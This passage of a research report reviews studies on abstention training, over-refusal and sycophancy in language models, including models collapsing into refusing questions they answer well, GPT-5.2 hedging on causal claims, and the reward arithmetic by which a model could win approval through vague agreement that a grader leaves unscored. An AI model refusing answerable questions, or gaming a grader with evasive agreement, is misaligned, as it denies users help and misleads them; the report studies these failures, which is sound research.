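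When a model keeps getting a question wrong, abstaining is the right response for now. But a model that stops trying cannot learn to answer, and results with the binary reward show that it could have learned a good deal. The penalty can also make the model abstain on questions it already answers well.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this can happen. Let s be the probability that the model answers a question, v the log-odds of s, and q the chance that the answer is right. The reward pushes v by

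s(1 − s)[(1 + L)q − L]

The usual penalty for departing from the original model adds a pull of

βs(1 − s)(v₀ − v)

where v₀ is the original value and β the strength of the pull. Both forces contain the factor s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore receives hardly any push to start again, from the reward or from the pull that should have kept it near its starting point.

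In their analysis, this leads to collapse only if three conditions hold. Answering every question must lose points on average, the model must use the same mechanism to decide whether to answer different questions, and it must sometimes abstain during training. If each question had a separate setting, the model's accuracy on that question would determine whether it became more or less likely to answer it. With a shared mechanism, training on hard questions can also make the model answer easy ones less often.

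To test this, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. They tracked 500 separate questions that the model could usually answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. This is a clear case of excess refusal, because the model was still right 94–97% of the time when forced to answer. When they repeated the training with the reward signal from the hard questions switched off, the median stayed at 1.000.

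The collapse isn't always permanent. In a single run with a 7B model, it lasted about 6,000 steps. The median then returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65. The researchers built their question mixtures to meet the first condition, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary training meets it.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (*Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, 2026) trained two small models on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know", and varied the reward for abstaining. The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

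| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite got 46.8% of questions right and Qwen 67.5%. A model whose accuracy is below the threshold scores worse by answering everything than by abstaining. Granite's accuracy is between the second and third thresholds, and its abstention rate jumps from 7% to 78% between those two. Qwen's accuracy is above all four thresholds, though only just above the last, and it never collapses into abstention. Both results fit this condition well, but they come from only two models and a test set of about 100 questions.

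Whether a model starts with more wrong answers than right ones may also explain why the same reward worked in one study and failed in another. Before training, Llama with retrieval answered 48.8% of CRAG questions correctly and 43.5% incorrectly. On Natural Questions, in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, it answered 38.7% correctly and 55.3% incorrectly. Starting with more wrong answers is necessary for collapse but not sufficient. Without retrieval, Qwen started with more wrong answers than right ones on CRAG, but after Wei and colleagues trained it, it abstained on only about two thirds of the questions.

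Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel the effect of a large penalty. Suppose L is 9, and a group contains seven abstentions and one answer. The answer's advantage is about −2.65 if it is wrong and +2.65 if it is right, the same as with a penalty of 1. Once a model rarely answers a question, training therefore encourages answering if the chance of being right is above 50%, rather than the 90% the penalty was meant to require. The model can end up abstaining on questions it knows the answer to and occasionally guessing on questions it is only 60% sure of.

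### Rewards that depend on the question

If a fixed reward for abstaining is the problem, the reward could vary with the model's ability to answer the question. KARL estimates that ability from the group of replies to the same question. A right answer earns +1 and a wrong answer earns −1. Abstaining earns −1 if at least one reply in the group is right, and +1 if none is.

The first stage of training uses a binary reward for half of the questions and the new reward for the other half. The second stage uses the new reward for every question. Under the binary reward, a group containing only wrong answers and abstentions has no effect on training.

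Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, work with models that search Wikipedia before answering. Their method, AWA-RL, estimates the model's chance p of answering each training question correctly before the training starts. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns

1 − p^γ

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 1, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%. With the authors' preferred value of 0.2, it should answer when the chance is above about 25%. The method also lowers the reward for abstaining whenever the model abstains more than expected across a batch, and raises it when the model abstains less.

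Both studies compared their method with fixed rewards. KARL's results are for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, and AWA-RL's are for Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of multi-step questions. The Qwen model had already learned to search by imitating a stronger model.

| Study | Reward | Right | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Binary | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 |
| Gao and colleagues | Fixed three-level | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 |
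| Gao and colleagues | KARL, first stage only | 50.6 | 31.4 | 18.0 |
| Gao and colleagues | KARL, both stages | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing for abstaining | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fixed 0.2 for abstaining | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 |

AWA-RL gives 4.1 points more right answers than the fixed reward of 0.2, with almost the same number of false ones. Its advantage narrows when the model is more cautious. With γ at 0.5, it gives 1.5 points more right answers than a fixed reward of 0.4, but also 1.7 points more false ones.

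KARL gives 7.8 points more right answers than the fixed reward and 5.2 points more false ones, so it is better only if a false answer does less than about one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good. On biomedical questions outside its training set, it gives 18.7 points more right answers and 5.5 points more false ones, which is a more favourable result. Gao and colleagues report that the second stage lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 42.7%, although they say that it turns errors into abstentions without sacrificing accuracy.

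Some of KARL's extra false answers may come from its test of what a model knows. If the model gives eight replies, a question it gets right 10% of the time has a 57% chance of counting as known. When that happens, the reward penalizes abstaining, even though 90% of the model's answers to the question are false.

AWA-RL was designed partly to stop a model from refusing because searching is hard. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and gave a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining, the model abstained 99.9% of the time. A model maximising its expected score would have answered any question it had more than a 5% chance of getting right. The model may have abstained anyway because, in groups without a right answer, the advantage of abstaining doesn't depend on the size of the reward. With AWA-RL and γ at 0.2, the same model abstained on 24.6% of questions and answered 45.9% correctly.

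Training can also leave a model abstaining too rarely, because it can only reinforce replies that the model sometimes gives. When Gao and colleagues used only the binary reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, even though the second stage rewarded abstention. Jha and colleagues had similar trouble with open-ended mathematics problems, on which Granite said "I don't know" 0.03% of the time before training and 0% after. They got it to abstain by first training it to imitate abstentions on questions it had failed. In one such run it abstained on 44.4% of the problems, but only 39% of its remaining answers were right, whereas withholding answers at random would have kept accuracy at about 46%, its level before training.

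Che and colleagues propose removing the choice from training altogether. The model must answer every question and report a confidence c between 0 and 1, and it earns

α · y + 1 − (y − c)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is greater than 1. The last part, known as the Brier score, is highest on average when the reported confidence matches the true chance of being right. It isn't enough alone. A model that reports its confidence honestly and is right with probability q earns 1 − q(1 − q) on average, which is 0.79 if q is 0.3 and 1 if q is 0. The model would then gain by making sure it got hard questions wrong, and the reward for correctness prevents this.

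The developer applies a confidence threshold only when people use the model. In the experiments with the 1.5B model, the share of questions where confidence exceeded the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and calibration improved. This resembles the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, since in both cases the model learns how confident to be and someone else sets the threshold. However, a classifier estimated the confidence from the model's activations. Whether a model can learn to report its confidence reliably in words remains untested.

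### Hedging on causal questions

The training experiments all used small models. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* tests commercial ones for excess refusal. Its author, Edward Chang, gave models short scenarios and asked whether a causal claim about each was justified. For claims about what would have happened in other circumstances, a model could answer "valid", "invalid" or "conditional", meaning the scenario doesn't give enough information to decide.

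GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time, which Chang calls paralysis. It rejected only 20% of the invalid claims, while the older GPT-4-Turbo rejected 75%. When a second step checked each answer against the model's reasoning and sent back those that didn't follow from it, GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" less often and judged more claims correctly. This suggests that its reasoning often supported a verdict even when it answered "conditional".

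The size of the problem is uncertain because the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. Its error breakdown classifies 59.5% of GPT-5.2's replies as correct and only 15% as excessive hedging, compared with 12% for GPT-4-Turbo.

On simpler questions about whether an association was causal, Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of the valid claims and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 40%. Rejecting a valid claim is a wrong answer rather than an abstention, although Chang groups it with over-refusal. A model that learns to distrust causal claims in general can therefore make more errors.

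Chang suggests that safety training may teach models to refuse as a habit, but says he can't establish this without access to the models' weights and training records. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4-Turbo also differ in many ways besides any penalties on false claims. Chang's study is evidence that capable models can hedge too much, but the collapse experiments by Che and colleagues are much better evidence that penalties can cause this.

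### What the model gives up

The training experiments show a trade-off between false claims and coverage, the share of questions a model answers. Better training can reduce false claims with less loss of coverage, but some loss will remain as long as models can't perfectly distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

No user in the training experiments stated an opinion or objected to an answer, so the experiments can't show a trade-off between fabrication and sycophancy. The rewards give little reason to expect sycophancy to rise, because a grader that checks answers against the truth will penalise a false answer whether the model invented it or took it from the user. This protection fails if the model can avoid the penalty another way, such as by agreeing with the user in terms too vague for the grader to count as a claim.

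## Do penalties on false claims push models into agreeing with the user?

A model that risks a penalty for false claims can abstain, but it can also agree with the user without saying anything checkable. Suppose a user writes that Adam Kalai probably finished his dissertation in 2005 (he finished in 2001) and asks whether that fits the rest of his career. A model that doesn't know the year could reply that the timeline makes sense. This evasive agreement makes the user more confident in a false date, even though the reply gives no date for a grader to mark wrong.

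Penalties could also increase sycophancy by making a model less confident in its answers, since a user may then need less pressure to change them. Better grading would remove the incentive for evasive agreement, but it would not restore the lost confidence.

### What the grader leaves unscored

Take the same scoring rule as before (1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong one), and suppose that endorsing the user's view also earns a small approval *a*, perhaps because the developer adds the score of a reward model that favours agreement. If the grader checks only the claims a model makes itself, evasive agreement always earns *a*. A model with probability p of being right then does better by giving its own answer only if

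p − L(1 − p) > a

and therefore

p > (L + a) / (1 + L)

With a false-claim penalty *L* of 1 and an approval reward *a* of 0.2, the model gives its own answer only when it is more than 60% confident. Without the approval reward, the threshold would be 50%, and the model would abstain below it. With the reward, the model never abstains when a user has stated a view, because agreeing always scores above zero, the score for abstaining. Even a tiny reward turns every such abstention into agreement, and a larger one also makes the model replace more of its own answers with agreement.

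Now suppose the grader also scores the claim that the model endorses, and that this claim has probability q of being true. Agreement then earns

q − L(1 − q) + a

The table compares the expected rewards under the two graders when the model's own answer has a 45% chance of being right and the user's claim has a 30% chance. L is 1 and *a* is 0.2.

| Reply | Grader ignores endorsed claims | Grader scores endorsed claims |
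|---|---|---|
| Gives its own answer | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Agrees with the user | +0.2 | −0.2 |

The penalty is the same in both columns, but the model should agree under one grader and abstain under the other.

Approval still favors agreement when the endorsed claim is scored. Agreeing has a higher expected reward than abstaining when q is above (L − a)/(1 + L), which is 40% here, compared with 50% without approval. It also has a higher expected reward than the model's own answer when q + a/(1 + L) is greater than p. In effect, approval adds a bonus of a/(1 + L) to the probability of the user's claim. The next table shows how this bonus and the threshold for unscored agreement change with the penalty, with *a* still at 0.2.

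| Penalty L | Endorsements ignored: gives its own answer only if p exceeds | Endorsements scored: bonus to the user's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

A heavier penalty on false claims pushes a model toward agreeing with the user if the grader ignores the model's endorsements of the user's claims, and away from agreeing if the grader scores them. A developer who saw sycophancy rise after increasing the penalty should check whether the grader scores endorsements before concluding that being honest about facts conflicts with disagreeing with users when they are wrong.

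Such a gap in the grading could easily arise. A grader that checks replies against a reference answer may treat an evasive reply as an abstention because it finds no answer to compare. The judge in *SPINE* ignores conditional endorsements, which is reasonable for measurement, but a training reward with the same rule would leave those endorsements unpenalised. It is also plausible that agreement would earn approval, though not on every prompt. The reward models that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested favoured agreement with mistaken users on only a minority of prompts.

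GRPO can magnify a small approval, just as it can magnify a small reward for abstaining. For example, in a group of seven abstentions and one evasive agreement, the agreement has the same advantage whether *a* is 0.2 or 0.01. In practice, reward models also respond to length, tone and many other features, so an approval smaller than this noise would have less effect than the calculation suggests.

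These formulas show which behaviour earns more reward, but a model does not always learn that behaviour. As with abstention, training can reinforce evasive agreement only if the model sometimes produces it.

### How confidence protects an answer

The argument about confidence has three premises:

1. Penalties on false claims lower a model's confidence in its answers, including right ones.
2. A model changes a right answer when the user's influence exceeds its confidence in that answer.
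3. The penalties do not reduce the user's influence by as much as they reduce the confidence.

If all three hold, the model yields more often. The second premise has the best support. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, give it an exact form for questions with two options, one true and one false. They measure how strongly a model prefers the truth by

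S = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

The truth margin, S₀, is the value of S on a neutral prompt. The push is how much S changes under pressure toward the false answer. The model switches to the false answer when the push is larger than the margin.

Suppose a model gives the true answer a probability of 99%, so its margin is 4.6. A push of 3 from the user lowers the margin to 1.6, and the model still gives the truth a probability of 83%. If training had lowered its initial confidence to 85%, the margin would be only 1.7, and the same push would reduce the probability of the truth to 22%. The model would then switch to the user's answer, so training would have made it more sycophantic without increasing the weight it gives the user's claim.

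De Marez and colleagues applied this measure to 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly on the neutral prompt and at least once in 20 free-form attempts. They added one of 13 statements to each question, eight of which endorsed the false answer. Endorsement by an expert changed 55% of answers, compared with 47% for a user who was very sure and 17% for one who was very unsure. The other five statements, such as the user claiming to be a professor, endorsed no answer and changed fewer than 1%.

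To see what post-training does, De Marez and colleagues compared base models, which are only pretrained, with their instruction-tuned versions. On the same questions, base models switched answers 23.3% of the time and tuned models 16.3%. The median truth margin was 10.75 units higher after tuning. Tuned models also moved a median of 2.67 units further under pressure, but the higher margin more than offset this. After adjusting for the wider spread of margins in tuned models, the researchers found no reliable difference in sensitivity to pressure. On this evidence, tuned models resist users mainly because they are surer of their answers.

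De Marez and colleagues raise the concern that some training methods, if they succeed in reducing the overconfidence that RLHF leaves behind, may also remove the margin that protects right answers. Neither accuracy nor calibration scores would reveal the loss. The researchers did not test this possibility.

A developer can't predict a model's sycophancy from its confidence alone. Tuning lowered the worst-case switching rate in 17 of 23 matched pairs, but it often failed to help small models and sometimes made them much worse. In five of the six pairs where the tuned model did worse, the models had at most 4 billion parameters. In models of up to 2 billion parameters, tuning added less margin and increased sensitivity to pressure even after the adjustment for spread.

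### Firm answers in conversation

A model's confidence does much less to protect its answer from a user's suggestion once the model has already replied. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 model versions from five lineages, at stages from the base model to the released one. On four sets of multiple-choice questions, they measured how far the model's answer led the option that a user suggested (the "gap") and how much the suggestion reduced that lead (the "push"). In one condition the suggestion came before the question, and in another it came in a second message, after the model had answered.

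When the suggestion came first, the results fitted the confidence argument well. The statement "I think the answer is X" shifted a model toward X by an amount that varied at most two- or threefold between its least and most confident answers, while its lead for the preferred answer over the next-best option grew several-fold. Models therefore switched far less often on the questions they were surest about. Post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times larger without a matching rise in accuracy, and the released models switched less than their base models.

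The table shows how often models abandoned correct answers on MMLU in the three conditions. The firmest answers are those to the fifth of questions on which the model's lead was largest.

| User's message | Post-trained models, all right answers | Post-trained models, firmest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| "I think the answer is X", before the question | 12–52% | A few percent |
| "I think the answer is X", after the model's reply | 61–100% | From about a quarter to 100% |
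| A bare objection, after the model's reply | Varies by model | 6–52% in released models |

In the second condition, every tuned version of OLMo-2 abandoned all of its most firmly held answers, and the released versions of Mistral and Llama-3.1 abandoned nearly all of theirs. Lowering these models' confidence could hardly make them give in more in this condition. It could still make the released version of Qwen2.5 give in more, because that model abandoned nearly all of its least firmly held answers but only about a quarter of its most firmly held ones.

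The results from the bare objection also give a reason to doubt that confidence is the main influence on whether a model gives in during conversation. Yao and colleagues could test three base models with this objection, and all three mostly kept their answers. The post-trained models were much more confident, so they should have given in less if confidence were the main influence. Instead, they gave in more often than their base models at every level of confidence. Post-training seems to have taught them a separate habit of backing down when someone disagrees. A penalty on false claims could strengthen or weaken that habit without changing confidence.

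Some of the push may not be deference either. When Yao and colleagues only mentioned an option ("One of the listed options is B"), it moved models between half as far and just as far as saying that a professor had endorsed it. De Marez and colleagues attribute switching to endorsement because their five control statements changed almost no answers, but none of those statements named an option, so their experiment can't separate the effect of endorsing an answer from the effect of naming it. A less confident model might therefore become easier to distract as well as to persuade.

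### Which confidence would a penalty remove?

The weakest premise is that penalties lower a model's confidence in right answers. A penalty can change when a model answers without changing which answer it prefers. Che and colleagues drove models to abstain on nearly every question, but the models stayed accurate when forced to answer. That accuracy doesn't show how strongly they preferred the right answers to the alternatives.

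If a penalty does lower confidence, a model that can tell its wrong answers from its right ones should lose confidence mainly in the wrong ones. Those answers would then be easier to correct, because, as Yao and colleagues point out, a large lead makes wrong answers harder to change, as well as right ones. Yielding would rise only to the extent that the model also became less sure of its right answers. The same training could thus reduce errors that resist correction, increase yielding, or do both, depending on how well the model tells right answers from wrong ones.

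The third premise can also fail, because training may shrink the push along with the margin. In the example above, confidence fell from 99% to 85% while the push stayed at 3. If the push had shrunk in proportion to the margin, it would be about 1.1, and the model would still give the true answer a probability of 65%. Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence, divides all of a model's output scores by one number. This cannot change which answer scores highest, so a model that always gives its top answer would be exactly as sycophantic as before.

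Training that targets particular overconfident answers is more likely to do harm. Yao and colleagues found that the push varied much less across questions than the gap did, which suggests that lowering the gap on a few questions would leave much of the push in place. But they compared different questions rather than the same question before and after such training. The questions a model answers firmly are probably easier, or more common in its training text, and those differences could also affect the push.

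Abstention can also lead to sycophancy. A model that says "I don't know" has given no answer of its own, so it may adopt one the user suggests. In the study by Liu and colleagues, Qwen-Plus with reasoning on did so for 56% of the questions where it had said it didn't know.

Suppose a penalty makes a model abstain on 100 questions it used to answer with fabrications, and users then state a false belief about each one. At Qwen-Plus's rate, the model would agree with about 56 of the users and abstain on the other 44. It would give fewer false answers than before, but all 56 would repeat the user's mistake. Sycophancy would have increased only if, before the penalty, the model would have dropped its fabricated answer to agree with fewer of these users.

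The usual measure of sycophancy would miss these cases because it counts only changes to answers that were right at first. It could even show an improvement. For example, if a model's right answers are split into five equal groups, from least to most firm, it might yield to users on 60%, 40%, 25%, 15% and 10% of the answers in each group, an average of 30%. If a penalty then makes the model abstain on the least firm group when asked neutrally, those questions drop out of the measure and the average falls to 22.5%, although the model is no better at resisting users on any question.

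### Steering against hallucination

A more direct test is to reduce a model's hallucination and then measure its sycophancy. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) did this by steering Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. It used five methods, which differ in how they find a direction in the activations and how they apply it. Some add a multiple of the direction to the activations, while others remove the part of the activations that points along it. After steering a model toward one goal, the paper tested it on a wide range of other behaviours.

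They steered separately against two kinds of hallucination. Intrinsic hallucination conflicts with a text supplied in the prompt. Extrinsic hallucination asserts something that neither the prompt nor the training text supports, so it is closer to fabrication. They measured extrinsic hallucination with short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia.

The two tests handle abstention differently. Some passages in the intrinsic test do not contain the answer, and the correct response is to say so. On the Wikipedia questions, a judge model labels each reply correct, incorrect or unverifiable, but the paper does not specify how unverifiable replies affect the final score, so a model that abstained more could have gained or lost points. The paper also describes improvements on this test as gains in accuracy, which is a poor measure of fabrication if abstentions count as failures.

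The sycophancy test consists of 110 prompts from DarkBench, a set of tests for manipulative chatbot behaviour. GPT-4o judged whether each reply showed even slight dishonesty that reinforced the user's existing views, such as encouraging climate scepticism in someone who reads sceptical newspapers. The test covers some factual sycophancy, but it doesn't compare a model's answer with its answer to a neutral prompt.

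Siu and colleagues measure side effects as the root mean square of the changes in the scores they were not trying to improve. They group sycophancy with three other social behaviours: favouring the developer's brand, claiming human traits and trying to keep the user talking. The table gives the results for that group in percentage points, both overall and separately for harmful and beneficial changes.

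| Steering goal | Overall change | Harmful part | Beneficial part | Harmful share of squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less hallucination | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 62% |
| Less bias | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Fewer refusals of harmful requests | 12.9 | 12.9 | 1.5 | 99% |

Steering against hallucination moved sycophancy scores in both directions, and the changes were only slightly larger than those from steering against bias, which has no obvious connection with sycophancy. If reducing hallucination pushed models strongly into agreement, the changes in the first row should be mostly harmful. On a test of 110 prompts, 4.2 points is fewer than five replies. The benchmark can detect larger effects, since steering models to comply with harmful requests consistently made their sycophancy scores worse.

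Sycophancy could still have risen, with improvements in the other three behaviours partly offsetting the rise in the grouped figure. The judge's scores are also uncertain, since its agreement with human raters on DarkBench averaged 0.71 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Siu and colleagues advise reading the social results as trends.

Much of the steering also failed to reduce hallucination. The table shows the improvement in hallucination divided by the total side effects on other behaviours. A negative number means hallucination got worse.

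| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | −0.96 | 0.32 | 1.16 |
| CAA | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| DIM | −0.66 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| LAT | −0.31 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| PCA | −0.79 | 1.71 | 0.57 |

Four of the five methods made Gemma hallucinate more, so its results are little help in judging the effects of hallucinating less. Using PCA on Llama gave the best ratio, with less hallucination and improvements in some of the social behaviours. A strict trade-off would predict the opposite, but this is only one of 15 combinations.

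Other side effects suggest that steering often disrupts a model in ways unrelated to the behavior it targets. In one setting designed to limit such damage, steering Llama against intrinsic hallucination made it comply with some harmful requests and express much more bias. An increase in sycophancy after steering might therefore reflect general disruption. In their main experiments, Siu and colleagues discarded steering directions that changed the model's output too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled.

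The experiments also do not test the reward argument. Steering changes activations directly, so the model gets no reward for evading a grader or winning approval. Siu and colleagues did not measure whether steering against sycophancy changes hallucination, so their results cover only one direction of the supposed trade-off.

*H-Neurons* reports that models generally deferred to users less when certain neurons were suppressed. If those neurons do cause fabrication, this is some evidence against the idea that reducing fabrication increases sycophancy. Penalising a model's false claims may work quite differently, because training can reinforce any behaviour that the grader scores highly, including evasive agreement with the user.

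## Do the two failures rise and fall together across models?

Researchers can also look for a link between sycophancy and fabrication by comparing existing models. If reducing one failure increases the other, the least sycophantic models should tend to fabricate most. Both failures should be common in the same models if they share a cause. Several studies from 2026 make this comparison, and most find that more sycophantic models also tend to fabricate more. But the models also differ in size, age and training, and some of the studies define the failures so that one reply can count as both.

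### An audit of eight Gemini models

In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), independent researcher Patrick Keough tested eight versions of Google's Gemini, from generations 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, on 350 prompts designed to elicit sycophancy. A judge model rated each of the 8,830 replies from 1 to 5 for sycophancy and, on a separate scale, for untruthfulness. The two scores had an overall rank correlation of 0.40, which rose from 0.30 in generation 2.0 to 0.41 in 2.5 and 0.50 in 3.0. Keough concludes that the two failures tend to occur together rather than trade off, and that sycophancy, when it occurs, now reduces truthfulness more than it did in older generations.

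The main problem with this conclusion is that the two scales overlap. The untruthfulness scale gives its worst score to a reply that "invents facts or agrees with user errors", so a reply that only repeats the user's false claim scores badly on both. A hypothetical set of 1,000 replies shows how much correlation this overlap can create.

| Type of reply | Replies | Containing a fabrication | Untruthful on a scale like Keough's |
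|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the user's false claim | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Flatters the user without a false claim from the user | 250 | 5 | 5 |
| Not sycophantic | 700 | 14 | 14 |

Fabrication occurs in 2% of replies in every row, so it is unrelated to sycophancy. Yet the scale marks 55 of the 300 sycophantic replies as untruthful and only 14 of the 700 others, a correlation of 0.30. The overall proportions are close to those in the audit, where 27% of replies scored at least 2 for sycophancy and 6% scored above 1 for untruthfulness.

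The same overlap can raise the correlation. If the model in the example flattered users 100 times instead of 250, and still fabricated in 2% of replies, the correlation would be 0.46. This might explain part of the rise in correlation between Gemini 2.5 and 3.0, because average sycophancy without special instructions fell from 2.64 to 2.01. It can't explain the rise between 2.0 and 2.5, when average sycophancy increased from 1.90 to 2.64.

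Another weakness is the judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which was also one of the eight models under test. It gave all its scores for a reply in one pass, and a judge that marks a reply down for one fault may lower its other scores too. Gemini also had no reference answers to check facts against. Keough acknowledges this and describes the correlation as a co-occurrence within one evaluator's judgements.

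The human ratings give little support to the judge's scores. Five people, including Keough and three members of his family, rated 73 of the replies. Their sycophancy scores had a correlation of only 0.23 with the judge's, and the judge's truthfulness scores were about half a point higher than theirs. The same 350 prompts also recur across models and instructions, so Keough estimates that the 8,830 replies carry only about as much information as 1,716 independent ones.

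Keough also tested two system prompts. A short one, which told the model to put truth above agreement and to challenge false premises, cut average sycophancy from 2.21 to 1.16. A longer one, which made the model identify the user's persona, check the facts and choose a stance before replying, cut the average to 1.42. Untruthfulness had much less room to fall, because 94% of all untruthfulness scores were already at the minimum and only about 530 replies in the whole audit could have scored better.

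The overall correlation of 0.40 combines replies given with and without these prompts. The short prompt targets both agreement and factual error. If it lowered both scores, it would have strengthened the correlation even if neither failure affects the other.

### Accuracy, size and sycophancy

A cleaner comparison counts sycophancy only on questions a model can answer. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 open models 42,608 factual questions, first alone and then with a right or wrong opinion from the user, phrased in 21 ways. Their sycophancy rate is the share of initially right answers that become wrong when the user states a wrong opinion.

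Across the 14 models, accuracy and the sycophancy rate had a correlation of −0.73, so the more accurate models tended to be less sycophantic. The estimate is rough because there are so few models. A standard 95% interval runs from about −0.91 to −0.33, and it is probably too narrow because it treats models from the same family as independent.

Another result from the same experiment suggests that this correlation partly reflects something other than deference. Seo and colleagues counted how often a model dropped a right answer after the user stated the same answer. Deference can't explain these changes, because agreeing with the user would have meant keeping the answer. This rate correlated with accuracy at −0.80, at least as strongly as sycophancy did. Weaker models seem to have less stable answers, which change when almost anything in the prompt changes. But this instability can't explain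 all of the sycophancy, since models dropped about 4.5% of right answers when the user was right and 19.5% when the user was wrong.

A model's knowledge probably also affects both failures. The researchers graded each question's difficulty by how many of three reference models could answer it. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the tested models gave up 47% of their right answers on science and technology questions that none of the three could answer, and 11% on those that all three could answer. A model that knows a fact better is therefore less likely to get it wrong or abandon it, so better knowledge can reduce both kinds of false answer even if nothing else connects them.

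Larger models yielded to users less often, with most of the improvement coming between 1 billion and 10 billion parameters. But they were no better at correcting their own errors when the user proposed another wrong answer. The models that yielded most also corrected themselves least, with a correlation of −0.65. This is the opposite of what one might expect if resisting users made models stubborn, but differences in general ability could also produce this correlation.

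Accuracy measures fabrication only roughly here, as in the experiments by Ma and colleagues. The prompt required a word or phrase, and the scoring would count an attempt to abstain as a wrong answer. In the Artificial Analysis results, the most accurate model gave more false answers than a less accurate one that abstained more often.

*SycoPhantasy* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) reports an even stronger relation with size. The researchers tested six small models that can read images on 173,810 computer-generated portraits of fantasy characters, each with a written description. The models scored from 0 to 100 how well each portrait matched its description, and explained the score. The researchers called a reply sycophantic if the score was at least 70 but the explanation mentioned less than 30% of the described features, weighted by how distinctive they were. They excluded explanations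 that mostly copied the description.

The failure in this test is closer to fabrication, because the model asserts a good match without giving an adequate basis. It is not sycophancy as this report uses the word, because no user gave an opinion. The failure rate fell as models grew, from 22.3% in a model with 450 million parameters to between 6% and 12% in models with 4 to 8 billion. The correlation between the rate and the logarithm of model size was −0.96.

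That figure depends heavily on the smallest model. Without it, the correlation among the other five is about −0.71, which could easily arise by chance with only five models. The rate also depends on how generously a model scores. MiniCPM-V, the largest model, mentioned the fewest of the described features, yet it had the second-lowest rate because its average score was only 56, which left it fewer high scores to justify.

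### How greater ability can hide a trade-off

Suppose a developer makes two versions of a small model and two of a large one, and tests all four on the same questions.

| Model | Sycophantic replies | Fabrications |
|---|---|---|
| Small, version A | 40 | 30 |
| Small, version B | 30 | 40 |
| Large, version A | 20 | 10 |
| Large, version B | 10 | 20 |

At either size, choosing version B over version A removes 10 sycophantic replies and adds 10 fabrications, a one-for-one trade-off. But across all four models, the two failures have a correlation of +0.6, because the large versions do better on both. Each size has its own trade-off frontier, and the large size's frontier is closer to zero.

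A partial correlation estimates the relation between two failures at a fixed level of ability. Write S for sycophancy, F for fabrication and C for capability. Then

r(SF at fixed C) = [r(SF) − r(SC) · r(FC)] / √([1 − r(SC)²] · [1 − r(FC)²])

In the example, each failure has a correlation of −0.89 with size. The numerator is 0.6 − 0.8 and the denominator is 0.2, so the result is −1.

Researchers can just as easily make the opposite mistake of inferring from a positive correlation that the two failures share a cause other than capability. If the failures each have a correlation of −0.8 with capability and are otherwise unrelated, they will have a correlation of 0.64 with each other. If their correlation were 0.5, it would still be clearly positive, but the partial correlation controlling for capability would be about −0.39, a moderate trade-off among equally capable models.

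This formula requires separate measurements of both failures and of capability in the same models. Keough's two scores overlap, Seo and colleagues measured accuracy instead of fabrication, and Shah and colleagues measured only one of the two failures. Their correlations are therefore compatible with a common cause, independence or a trade-off.

Capability doesn't reduce every kind of sycophancy, however. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 91.9% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 62.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but their average sycophancy scores in Keough's audit were nearly identical, at 1.42 and 1.43. Much of the audit measured flattery. Without special instructions, prompts demanding praise for the user's intellect or abilities produced an average score of 3.27, compared with 1.94 for prompts containing false assumptions about the world. Knowing more science helps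 a model reject false assumptions but does little to stop it from flattering users.

### Fewer invented references, more flattery

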